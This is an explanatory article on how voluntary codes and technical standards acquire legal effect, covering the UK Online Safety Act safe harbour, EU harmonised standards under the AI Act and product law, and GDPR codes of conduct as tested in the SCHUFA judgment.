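# The legal weight of voluntary safety codes in technology regulation

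## What is a voluntary code, and what legal effects can it have?

A voluntary code is a written set of practices that a company can decline to adopt without breaking the law. Governments use such codes in safety law for fields where technology changes quickly, such as machinery, personal data, social media and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Usually a statute sets a general goal, and a separate, much longer code describes how to reach it. Only the statute is binding, but a company may be in a worse legal position if it ignores the code and a far better one if it follows it.

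### Four kinds of text

People apply the word "voluntary" to at least four kinds of document, which differ in who writes them and who can change them.

A company can rewrite its own policy at any time. Frontier safety policies, in which AI developers publish how they will test and limit their most capable models, are of this kind. For an industry code, a trade association or a group of firms agrees on the text and members sign up to it, as chemical manufacturers did with their Responsible Care programme. A statutory code is one that a statute calls for, such as Britain's Highway Code or the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the GPAI Code). Nobody has to follow a statutory code merely because it exists, but the statute usually sets the legal consequences of following it.

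Technical standards come from recognised standards bodies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body adopts at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Compliance with the standard remains optional, although the law itself is binding.

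### Burden of proof and presumptions

Many of a code's legal effects work through rules about proof. The ordinary rule in civil cases, as student notes from Oxford University Press put it, is "he who asserts must prove". Someone who alleges that a machine was unsafe has the burden of proof, which means they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. Legislators can move this burden to the other side, or lighten it with a presumption, a rule that lets proof of one fact count as proof of another.

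Lieu (2024), in *Effectively Irrebuttable Presumptions*, describes a presumption as a rule that if fact X is true, then conclusion Y follows. For a safety standard, X could be "this machine matches the standard" and Y could be "this machine is as safe as the law requires". If the presumption is rebuttable, once the manufacturer proves X, the court accepts Y unless the other side rebuts the presumption. The evidence needed to do so varies. Under one American theory that Lieu describes, any contrary evidence ends the presumption; under another, the opponent must persuade the court that Y is false.

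Under a conclusive (or "irrebuttable") presumption, proving X establishes Y, even if there is evidence that the machine injured somebody. Lieu regards such a presumption as an ordinary rule of law in different words, and the US Supreme Court has taken the same view. California once conclusively presumed that a married woman's child was her husband's, provided the couple lived together and the husband was neither sterile nor impotent. The Court saw no difference between that presumption and a rule that the biological father could not be recognised as the legal father.

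The label "rebuttable" can mislead, because it does not show how hard a presumption is to rebut. Lieu's main example is a 2002 decision of the US Attorney General under which immigration judges presume certain drug trafficking convictions to be "particularly serious" crimes, a finding that blocks protection from deportation. The person can formally rebut this presumption but must first meet six criteria, and Lieu found only one publicly available case in two decades in which anybody had succeeded. Asylum law also presumes that a person who suffered persecution in the past has good reason to fear it in future, and the government regularly rebuts that presumption.

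### The scale of legal effects

The effects below run from weakest to strongest, judged by how far the code settles the legal question, whichever side that helps.

1. No effect. A software firm that keeps an internal testing checklist, never mentions it to outsiders and later drops it has broken no law by dropping it.
2. Evidence of reasonable care. Under section 38 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* (1988), breaching the Highway Code is not in itself a crime, but an injured cyclist can rely on the breach to help show that the driver was liable.
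3. A public promise that somebody can enforce. If a company advertises that it follows a privacy code and does not, the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue it for deceiving customers.
4. A factor in setting a fine. An EU data protection authority that has found a breach must consider whether the company adhered to an approved code of conduct.
5. A means of demonstrating compliance. A company that signs the GPAI Code can offer its adherence as evidence that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission may still find a breach.
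6. A rebuttable presumption. EU authorities presume that a toy built to a published harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.
7. A conclusive safe harbour. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 treats a service that takes the regulator's recommended measures as complying with the matching duties.
8. A duty. California passed a statute in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

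"Safe harbour" is a general term for a rule that wholly or partly protects a company that has followed a named code or standard. The protection may be much less than conclusive, so readers cannot tell from the term alone how much protection a rule gives.

If following a code is only a mitigating factor, it helps a company only after the company has been found in breach. If it is a means of demonstrating compliance, the company can offer it as evidence, but the regulator decides whether that evidence is enough. A rebuttable presumption of compliance gives the company significantly more protection because the regulator must produce its own evidence to overcome it.

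Different parts of a single text can also have different legal effects. *The Highway Code* (2024) marks some rules with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". These rules restate legal requirements, and a driver who disobeys one commits an offence under the legislation cited beside it. The other rules are advice that a court may use as evidence.

### A conclusive safe harbour: the UK Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act imposes safety duties on search engines and on services where users can see what other users post. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, writes codes of practice that recommend measures for meeting those duties. Section 49 provides that a service which takes the measures recommended for a duty "is to be treated as complying" with it. The section has no exception for a service that took every measure and still left users at risk. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, which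 accompanied its first codes, describes this as "deemed compliance" and acknowledges that the regulator has no discretion over it.

The safe harbour protects a service only if it takes all the recommended measures that are relevant to it, and Ofcom can still dispute whether it did. The protection also covers only the duties listed in section 49, including those on illegal content, children's safety and complaints. The duty to assess the service's own risks is not listed, so a service cannot meet that duty by adopting the recommended safety measures.

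Following a code conclusively shows that a service meets its duty, but services may instead take what the Act calls alternative measures. They must then have particular regard to users' privacy and freedom of expression, and keep a record of how their approach meets the duty. In assessing that approach, Ofcom must consider how far the measures extend across all areas of the service. Section 50, *Effects of codes of practice*, provides that departing from a code does not of itself make a service liable, although courts and Ofcom must take relevant provisions of the code into account as evidence.

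### Why legislators use codes, and the usual objection

The reason legislators give most readily for using codes is speed. A 2026 amendment to the Ofcom codes, for example, recommends that certain services use hash-matching, which compares digital fingerprints of images, to stop people from re-uploading intimate pictures shared without consent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* (2026) points out that the change creates no new statutory duty. Ministers only had to lay the draft before Parliament. Yet even on the fast track, Ofcom consulted on the measure in June 2025 and didn't publish its decision until the following May. The last stage can be much shorter. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom issued new measures on crisis response on 12 October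 2026 and they took effect on 2 November. Codes are probably quicker to change than Acts of Parliament, but a year is a long time for the industries they cover.

A second reason for using codes is expertise. Legislators do not know which image-matching tool works or how thick a machine guard should be, and the people who do mostly work in the industry. Ofcom describes part of its job as codifying what some services already do and pushing other high-risk services to do the same.

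Codes also allow flexibility, because methods can change without a change to the statute, and small firms need not use the same methods as large ones. But giving a code more legal weight can limit that flexibility. If following a code is enough to establish compliance, everyone must be able to tell whether a company has followed it. The Online Safety Act therefore requires measures to be clear and detailed. Ofcom cited this requirement when it rejected a proposal from the Online Safety Act Network, a civil society group, for a measure requiring services to address every risk they had identified. Ofcom believed services could not know what such a measure required of them. It acknowledges a tension between this kind of clarity and leaving room for innovation.

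The usual objection to codes is that industry writes its own rules. The preamble to the European Union's Regulation describes European standardisation as organised "by and for the stakeholders concerned", though it also lists independence from special interests among the founding principles. To limit this risk, EU legislators required standards bodies to encourage participation by consumer, environmental and social groups as well as firms. Under a 2022 amendment, only representatives of national standards bodies may decide to adopt a standard that the Commission has requested. This matters most at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies can take part directly.

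Keeping industry out of the drafting does not remove the problem. In Britain, Ofcom writes its own codes, but campaigners complain that companies still set the level. The children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation argued in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), a briefing to MPs supported by ten other organisations, that Ofcom admitted only measures industry had already tried and tested, and that often only technology companies had the evidence it demanded. The draft children's code contained 40 measures, but the charity said it did not address known risks such as livestreaming and disappearing messages. If the code had a weaker legal effect, the regulator could still act on a risk the code had missed. Under a conclusive safe harbour, it could not do so until somebody amended the code.

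*Holes not fixed*, a statement on the final illegal harms code by the charity 5Rights Foundation, warned of a "race to the bottom" in which services with better protections than the code recommends would cut back to its level. Some companies had a similar worry, including Airbnb, which told Ofcom that if the code was too prescriptive, firms might follow it to be safe and not invest in something more effective. Ofcom answered that services remain free to do more than the code recommends, and that it had strengthened the governance measures so that managers would have to keep track of the remaining risks. Services do have that freedom, but it gives them little incentive to do more. The critics, however, were predicting the code's effects from an argument about incentives. They wrote before the safety duties became enforceable in March 2025, when there was no record yet of what services did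 under the codes.

A code's legal weight and its influence on conduct are therefore separate questions. An optional code can work almost like a compulsory one. In *Online Safety Act illegal harms codes of practice now enforceable* (2025), the law firm Taylor Wessing advised that a service taking alternative measures would have to show that they were sufficient, and that the codes would be the easiest route for the vast majority of services. Ofcom recognises that some firms will prefer the safe harbour to any risk of getting it wrong. A binding duty, on the other hand, may change very little if no regulator enforces it. A code with no legal effect may also spread because large customers or insurers insist on it. The statute can establish only a code's legal weight. Finding out how regulators use the code requires their enforcement records, and finding out how it affects companies requires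 evidence of their behaviour before and after it was introduced.

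## What does following a harmonised standard prove in EU product law?

A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law unless shown otherwise, which is called a presumption of conformity. No EU government can then demand extra safety features before the product goes on sale, but a court hearing a buyer's claim against the seller does not have to apply the presumption.

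### From a legal requirement to a presumption

Since 1985, EU legislators have limited much of product law to essential requirements, which are broad goals such as that a toy must not choke a child, and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. Most of the procedure comes from the European Union's standardisation Regulation:

1. Legislators adopt a product law with essential requirements. The same law grants a presumption of conformity to products that match a published harmonised standard.
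2. The Commission asks one or more of the three European standards bodies to write the standard. CEN covers most products, CENELEC electrical equipment and ETSI telecommunications. The request fixes a deadline and the required content, and the body has one month to accept or refuse.
3. Technical committees draft the text by consensus, and representatives of the national standards bodies decide whether to adopt it.
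4. The Commission and the standards body assess whether the text fulfils the request.
5. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The text itself does not appear there, and companies normally buy it from a national standards body.
6. Products that match the standard now benefit from the presumption.
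7. A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it thinks the standard falls short of the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the reference.

Following a harmonised standard gives no presumption of conformity unless the standard's reference has been published in the Official Journal, however good the standard is. Consumer groups and rival manufacturers cannot formally object to a standard themselves, so they have to persuade a national government or the European Parliament to do it.

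These steps can take years even for simple products. In July 1998 the Commission asked CEN for standards on aggregates, the crushed stone and gravel that builders lay under floors and roads. CEN had to get its work programme endorsed, report on progress every year and submit its final drafts for confirmation. It approved one of the standards in September 2002, and the Commission published the reference in March 2003. The Court of Justice recounts this history in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a case about cracked floors that became the leading judgment on the legal status of standards.

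### What the presumption settles

In a 2024 judgment about toy standards, the Court of Justice held that a challenger must show either that the product does not match the relevant standard or that the standard itself is deficient. An inspector who thinks a toy is dangerous even though it matches the standard therefore cannot simply tell the manufacturer to prove that it is safe. A laboratory test may be enough to show a mismatch, but to show that the standard is deficient, the inspector has to dispute the judgment of the experts who wrote it.

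Governments also lose the power to add their own requirements. In 2014, the Court ruled against Germany for imposing additional requirements on construction products covered by harmonised standards.

The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. The aggregates standard, for instance, has an annex listing the clauses that support a presumption, and a manufacturer needs other evidence for any legal requirement those clauses don't cover. EU product laws also generally let authorities act against a compliant product that turns out to be dangerous, including by recalling it. Article 82 of the AI Act contains such a rule for high-risk AI systems.

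Private disputes are a further limit, and this was the main practical issue in *James Elliott*. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. The specification called for 225 mm of compacted stone under the floors, which Irish Asphalt supplied. Cracks later appeared in the floors and ceilings and made the building unusable, and the builder spent €1.5 million repairing it. It sued Irish Asphalt, blaming pyrite, a sulphur-bearing mineral, in the stone. Ireland's High Court agreed. Tests on stone from the building showed that it did not meet the Irish version of the European standard, particularly on sulphur.

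On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether a buyer could prove a breach only with the standard's own test methods, applied when the stone was supplied. It also asked whether Irish judges had to presume that stone made to the standard was of merchantable quality and fit for its purpose. The Court answered no to both questions. The EU law on construction products aimed only to remove barriers to trade, so it did not harmonise national rules of evidence or the terms of sales contracts. Meeting a standard can therefore allow a product to be sold throughout the EU without settling whether the seller delivered what the buyer paid for. Claims for injury also depend on national liability law.

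### Why an optional standard is hard to avoid

A manufacturer may prove conformity by other means, as the Court confirmed in the same judgment, but this is usually harder because the company has to devise its own tests and persuade an authority that they are good enough. It may have no other recognised standard to use, because the European Union's Regulation obliges national standards bodies to withdraw conflicting standards once a new harmonised one appears. Customers can also write a standard into their contracts, and a supplier that departs from it is then in breach even if product law allows the departure.

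For some products, following the standard also determines who checks them. Under the EU's Toy Safety Directive of 2009, a manufacturer can assess its own toy if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise it must spend time and money submitting the toy to a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state. EU legislators recognised this kind of pressure to follow a standard in a 1998 directive on technical rules, which treated a national law as a "de facto" technical regulation if it attached a presumption of conformity to following a specification.

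When a national law relies on one private body's certificate, manufacturers can in effect be compelled to obtain it. Fra.bo, an Italian manufacturer of copper pipe fittings, sought certification from the DVGW, a private German association that writes standards for drinking water equipment and certifies products against them. No harmonised standard covered the fittings. The DVGW rejected a test report from an Italian laboratory because it had not approved that laboratory. EU rules on the free movement of goods normally bind governments, so a German court asked whether they also applied to a private association.

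In 2012 the Court of Justice held that Article 34 TFEU, on the free movement of goods, applied to the DVGW, a private German certification body. It gave three reasons, according to the European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012). First, German law treated fittings with a DVGW certificate as compliant. Second, the only alternative, a report by an independent expert, was so expensive and administratively difficult that it was of little practical use. Third, virtually all German consumers bought certified fittings, although the law allowed water companies and their customers to agree otherwise. The DVGW therefore had the power to decide which fittings entered the German market.

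The ruling applies only to standards bodies whose certificates national law accepts as proof of compliance, and only where products without those certificates have trouble reaching the market. It is unclear how much trouble is required. Commentary on the European Law Blog raises the question of whether the result would have changed if some share of German consumers had ignored the DVGW's standards, or if the expert report had been easier to obtain. It also describes the Court's brief treatment of when a private body can justify a restriction as regrettable.

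### Standards that the public cannot read

The Official Journal contains only a reference to each harmonised standard, so people may have to pay to find out what the standard requires. In two disputes, one over cigarettes and one over toys, the Court had to decide whether this was acceptable.

The cigarette case concerned a mandatory standard. EU tobacco law caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them with methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Those methods leave uncovered the tiny ventilation holes in the filter, which smokers tend to cover. DutchNews' *Anti-tobacco campaigners welcome EU court ruling on tar checks* (2022) reported that when the Dutch public health institute covered the holes, it measured up to 26 times the official norm for tar. In 2018 a Dutch youth smoking prevention foundation,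 Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, and 14 other organisations asked the authorities to take such cigarettes off the market.

According to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-160/20 Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd and Others* (2022), the ISO method was valid and bound cigarette manufacturers. It did not bind the public generally, including health associations, because the EU had not published it in the Official Journal. A summary by the consultancy Obelis says the method could still bind manufacturers because they could get the official text through national standards bodies. The Court also held that the tobacco industry's involvement in writing ISO standards did not by itself make them invalid.

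A Rotterdam court concluded that the foundation could rely on another measuring method. The authorities appealed, and the case returned to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which decided in April 2026 that the EU must give people free and effective access to any technical standard that defines their legal obligations. This helped the foundation very little, because it had obtained the ISO standards during the litigation. The Court therefore held that the standards applied to it too, and that no other method could show a breach of the limits. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) welcomes the access rule but objects that authorities can no longer use methods closer to real smoking. The campaign site TabakNee makes the complaint more bluntly in *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*. Both sources are partisan, but the problem they describe is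 real. When a law accepts only one standard method, even good evidence that the method is wrong cannot establish a breach until the EU changes it.

Toy manufacturers can legally ignore the harmonised standards for toys. In 2018 the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards that support EU laws on toy safety and chemicals. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright and the lack of an overriding public interest in disclosure. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

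The Court of Justice overturned the earlier ruling in March 2024, holding that the standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. According to the headnote in IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024), the principles of the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance therefore created an overriding public interest in disclosure. The case concerned a request for four documents under the EU's access-to-documents law. The Court did not abolish copyright in standards or order the Commission to print them all in the Official Journal. Still, its reasoning would be hard to limit to toys, because any harmonised standard with a published reference has the same kind of legal effect.

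### Optional, privately written and part of EU law

The Court had first called a harmonised standard part of EU law in *James Elliott*. It reasoned that authorities must consult the standard to decide whether a product benefits from the presumption of conformity, so the standard has legal consequences even though a manufacturer can lawfully ignore it. The Court also relied on older case law that allows it to interpret non-binding EU measures. National courts can now ask the Court what a standard means, and one soon did. In its *Judgment of the Court (Eighth Chamber) of 14 December 2017* (2017), the Court considered whether a harmonised standard covered certain anchors for fastening façades.

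Lawyers disagree about how much follows from the phrase. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads it as concerning only the Court's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. That is a fair reading of *James Elliott* taken alone. But in the toy case, which did not involve that jurisdiction, the Court used the same status to override a refusal of access.

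Many academic lawyers see a problem of legitimacy, because a technical committee may decide in practice what "safe" means without being accountable to voters as legislators are. Medzmariashvili, in *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards?*, asked whether the EU may lawfully delegate rule-making power to standards bodies at all. The *James Elliott* ruling sharpened the dispute. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, described a "crisis of faith" among people who had taken the non-binding nature of standards for granted, and noted that the European Parliament called for more control and accountability in July 2017. Colombo and Eliantonio (2017), in *Harmonized technical standards as part of EU law*, wrote of "unresolved legitimacy concerns". Courts can annul legislation, and judicial review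 of standards may answer part of the objection. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, thought the *James Elliott* judgment opened the way for EU courts to become more closely involved in standardisation. Volpato, in *Transparency and Legal Certainty of the References to International Standards*, suggested that the cigarette ruling might please those who wanted general principles of EU law to apply to global standards as well.

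The Court's answer to the delegation problem was that the Commission stays in charge. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work, and the standard has no legal effect until the Commission publishes the reference. The standards bodies have concentrated on defending their copyright. On the day of the toy judgment, CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) emphasised that the Court had left that protection intact. This is probably partly because national standards bodies sell copies, and free access would reduce their sales.

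The Court's answer is fairly convincing for crushed stone, because the Commission told CEN which properties to cover, and chemists and engineers are the right people to judge how much sulphur stone can contain before floors crack. The answer is less convincing when a standard must address discrimination or human oversight, as the standards for AI do.

### High-risk AI systems

The AI Act applies the same mechanism to high-risk AI systems. These are either stand-alone systems in sensitive fields listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and biometrics, or AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as a safety component in a lift or a medical device. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

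Under Article 40, a system that matches a published harmonised standard is presumed to conform with whichever of these requirements the standard covers. The GPAI Code gives its signatories no such presumption. As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are technical rules it issues itself, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver a standard that does not adequately address fundamental rights. Common specifications are harder to ignore than a standard because a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, although the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes them only as a "means to comply with certain requirements".

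Article 43 decides who assesses the system before it goes on sale. For some systems the answer depends on whether the provider has applied the standards:

| High-risk AI system | Standards or common specifications applied in full | Standards missing or applied only in part |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | Provider may assess its own system | Notified body must assess it |
| Other systems in Annex III | Provider assesses its own system | Provider assesses its own system |
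| AI in a product whose own law ties self-assessment to standards | Provider may assess its own system if it has also applied the product standards | Notified body must assess it |

A company selling recruitment software gains only the presumption of conformity from following a standard, but a company selling facial recognition may also avoid needing an outside assessor.

These advantages depend on standards that have been slow to arrive. The Commission requested them in 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, and CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. The committee missed the deadline, and its first draft for public comment, on quality management, came out in October 2025. In July 2026 legislators were still citing the "delayed preparation of standards" as a reason to amend the Act.

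### Can a standard settle a question of fundamental rights?

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. For software that ranks job applicants, a standard can specify how to test whether equally qualified women are ranked below men, how large a sample to use and what to record. It is much harder to specify how large a difference is acceptable, because that depends on discrimination law and on the reasons for the difference, and courts decide it case by case.

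Critics of private standard-setting have reason to worry whether or not JTC 21 puts a number in a standard. A number could become very influential, because an authority that considered it too lenient would have to rebut the presumption of conformity. If the standard described only a process, a provider might earn the presumption by measuring and documenting a bias that it had done little to correct.

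Under either kind of standard, the presumption would cover only the AI Act's requirements. It would not protect an employer or provider against a claim under discrimination law, and data protection law would continue to apply. Equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. Article 41 also lets the Commission adopt common specifications if a standard handles fundamental rights badly. Following a standard can therefore show that a provider took the steps the AI Act requires, but not whether the software discriminated against a particular applicant.

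### The 2026 changes

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The most important change was to the timetable. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules apply within six or twelve months of its confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament both rejected this link and chose fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

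Stand-alone systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Delays in drafting the standards can no longer postpone these duties, so companies know when they begin. But if the standards are late again, providers will have to prove compliance without a presumption of conformity, and the Omnibus sets no deadline for JTC 21 to finish them. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design.

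New text in Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay" to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. A lift manufacturer, for example, could follow one document and avoid repeating tests and paperwork. Legislators want these joint standards to build on harmonised standards already published under both laws, so the joint standards will probably come after the basic AI standards.

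The Omnibus also restated the condition in Article 43(3) for avoiding a third-party assessment. Suppose a ride-on toy has an AI system that brakes to avoid collisions, and that the system counts as high-risk. Toy law lets the manufacturer do its own assessment if it has applied the toy standards in full. Under Article 43(3), it can do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Legislators added that a high-risk AI component does not by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. This helps little until the AI standards are complete, since a gap on a single requirement rules out self-assessment.

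More companies may therefore need notified bodies than the law's wording suggests, and few of these bodies have experience with AI. To help, the amendment lets bodies already approved under product laws assess AI systems too, on certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### A machine with an AI safety component

The Omnibus removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and required the Commission to write equivalent ones into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

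For example, a company might make circular saws for woodworking in which a camera watches the blade and a machine-learning model stops the motor when a hand comes too close. The model is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. A model that only adjusted the cutting speed to save energy would not be one unless its failure could endanger somebody. This example assumes that the hand-detection system is high-risk and that the new machinery requirements are in force.

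The company tests the model, documents the training data and sets up human oversight as the published AI standards prescribe. Until the Commission publishes references to AI standards for machinery, following the standards published under the AI Act creates a presumption that the system meets the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements. An authority that doubts that the saw's AI system complies must then find that it departs from the standards or that the standards are deficient. The company still has to show that the rest of the saw, including the blade guard and wiring, complies, and it can use the ordinary machinery standards to do so.

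Without the AI standards, the company can still sell the saw, but it has to show for itself that the saw complies with the law. It must decide how often the model may miss a gloved hand, choose how to measure this, and defend both choices with its own evidence. An assessor could reasonably disagree with either choice, and the company would have no official benchmark to cite.

The company may still need an outside assessment even if it follows the standards. The Machinery Regulation always requires a notified body for machine-learning safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour", whatever standards the company follows. It is less clear whether this includes a model that stops learning before the saw leaves the factory. If it does not, a more lenient rule for woodworking saws lets the manufacturer assess its own machine if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. But the temporary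 rule in the Omnibus covers only the presumption of conformity, so the company would need legal advice, or a notified body, before assuming that AI Act standards also allow self-assessment.

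## What is a code of conduct worth under data protection law?

A code of conduct under EU data protection law gives a company less protection than a harmonised standard does in product law. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, contains no presumption that a company following a code complies with it. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a code cannot justify a use of data that the GDPR forbids.

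### Drafting, approval and monitoring

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Its duties fall on controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and on processors, which handle data for a controller, as a cloud company does when it stores a hospital's patient records. Many of these duties are open-ended. Article 32, for instance, requires security "appropriate to the risk", which means something different for a hospital than for a florist. Articles 40 and 41 let an industry fill in such details for itself:

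1. A trade association, or another body that represents controllers or processors, drafts a code.
2. The association submits the draft to a national data protection authority, which must approve it if it provides sufficient safeguards.
3. If the code covers activities in several member states, the authority first asks for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit.
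4. A monitoring body, which the authority has accredited, checks that the companies that join actually follow the code.
5. The Commission may give a code that covers several member states general validity, which extends it across the EU.

In product law the Commission asks for a standard, whereas here the industry takes the first step and a regulator reviews the result.

A monitoring body must show the authority that it is independent, knows the industry and has no conflict of interest. It handles complaints. If a member breaks the code, the monitoring body must take action, such as suspending or expelling the member, and tell the authority. An authority can revoke a monitoring body's accreditation or fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its turnover, whichever is higher. Public bodies are exempt from this kind of monitoring, so the German notaries' code has no monitoring body.

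The EDPB's register, *Codes of conduct*, shows that some monitors are much closer to the industry than others. The code of CISPE, an association of cloud infrastructure companies, has three outside monitors, including the auditor EY CertifyPoint. An internal committee monitors the code for clinical research contractors. Scope Europe, a Brussels organisation, both owns and monitors the EU Cloud Code of Conduct. The GDPR allows such arrangements if the monitor can prove its independence, but a monitor that belongs to the code's owner has a reason not to drive members away.

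Even if a code has general validity, Article 40 does not oblige a company that has not joined the code to follow it. In practice, general validity matters mainly because Article 40(3) requires it before companies outside the EU can use a code as a basis for receiving personal data.

### Six legal effects and no presumption

The GDPR mentions adherence to an approved code in six main places:

| Article | Effect of adherence |
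|---|---|
| 24(3) | A controller can use it as an element in demonstrating that it meets its duties |
| 28(5) | A processor can use it as an element in showing that it offers the "sufficient guarantees" a controller must look for before hiring it |
| 32(3) | A controller or processor can use it as an element in demonstrating adequate security |
| 35(8) | Anyone assessing the impact of high-risk data use must take it into due account |
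| 46(2)(e) | A company can send data outside the EU on the basis of a generally valid code, if the recipient makes binding and enforceable commitments |
| 83(2)(j) | An authority must consider it when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large |

Articles 24, 28 and 32 allow adherence to a code to be used only as an "element" in demonstrating compliance. Suppose a cloud company follows its code exactly and attackers still steal a hospital's patient records. The authority must consider the code and monitoring reports that the company submits, but it can find the security inadequate without first proving that the code was deficient. An inspector who doubts the safety of a toy built to a harmonised standard does not have that freedom. Article 5(2) also requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR's basic principles, and joining a code does not shift that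 burden. The EU's AI Act later adopted much the same model for the GPAI Code.

Article 46(2)(e) is stronger because it permits data transfers that would otherwise be unlawful, but it is hard to use. In March 2022 the EDPB published final guidelines with what JD Supra, a legal news site, calls an exhaustive checklist of what such a code must contain. JD Supra's *First EU-wide Codes of Conduct for Cloud services* explains that the first two EU-wide cloud codes were not designed for transfers, although their owners planned to extend them.

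Under Article 83, adherence to a code is normally a mitigating factor, but EDPB guidelines let authorities treat a breach of the code as an aggravating circumstance if the breach is directly relevant to the infringement. Authorities weigh adherence together with ten other factors, such as the gravity of the infringement, whether it was intentional and how far the company cooperated. Even when a decision mentions a code, it may therefore be impossible to work out how much the code reduced the fine.

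### SCHUFA: a regulator approved the code, and the practice was still unlawful

The leading judgment on GDPR codes, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Joined Cases C-26/22 and C-64/22* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that tells lenders and other businesses how creditworthy people are. After insolvency proceedings, German courts released two people, UF and AB, from their remaining debts in December 2020 and March 2021. Germany's public insolvency register shows such a release for six months. SCHUFA copied the entries into its own database and kept them for three years, the period in the German credit agencies' code of conduct, which the competent authority had approved.

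A three-year storage period was already familiar in the industry. According to a SCHUFA position paper in the Bundestag's lobby register, Germany's old data protection act fixed storage periods for credit agencies, including three years in principle for payment defaults that people had since settled. Those provisions ended when the GDPR took effect. SCHUFA had an interest in presenting its practice as traditional, but the history helps explain why neither the agencies nor the regulators saw three years as a radical choice.

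UF and AB asked SCHUFA to delete the entries. It refused, and the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse found the storage lawful. When UF and AB sued, the commissioner argued that the German legislature had set no storage period for credit agencies and that the code filled the gap. He also argued that a court could check only whether the authority had dealt with the complaint, not whether its decision was right. The administrative court in Wiesbaden doubted both arguments. Among other questions, it asked the Court of Justice whether an approved code could "suspend the balancing of interests" that the GDPR requires.

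That balancing comes from Article 6(1)(f), which was SCHUFA's only possible legal basis. It allows a company to use personal data without consent if the company or somebody else has a legitimate interest, the use is necessary for that interest, and the person's rights do not override it. The Court accepted that lenders have a legitimate interest in knowing whether applicants are likely to repay. EU consumer credit law requires lenders to check this, and reliable information reduces fraud.

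SCHUFA lost on the other two conditions, which the Court considered together. A record of insolvency counts against a person who needs credit, so the Court regarded storing and passing it on as a serious interference with private life. The longer the agency keeps the data, the more serious the interference becomes. People are released from their debts so that they can take part in economic life again, and SCHUFA's practice would undermine that. Most importantly, German legislators had decided that after six months the debtor's interests outweigh the public's interest in access. The Court concluded that the credit industry's interests could not justify keeping the data longer than the public register did, so SCHUFA had to delete such entries as soon as possible. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether SCHUFA could hold a parallel copy even during the six months.

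The Court then addressed the code in a few paragraphs. It reasoned that codes specify how the GDPR applies in an industry, so the conditions they set for lawful use of data "cannot differ" from those in Article 6(1). If a code leads to a different result from the balancing test, courts cannot take it into account in that test. The Court did not treat regulatory approval as a reason to give the code some weight, or the code as evidence of what people in the industry reasonably expected.

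The Court also rejected the commissioner's narrow view of judicial review. Courts must fully examine the facts and the law when a person challenges an authority's decision on a complaint. This matters for codes because the authority that approves a code may later have to judge complaints about companies that follow it, and it will probably be reluctant to find that its approval was a mistake. Full review allows a court to make that finding instead.

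### What the revised code has done for SCHUFA since

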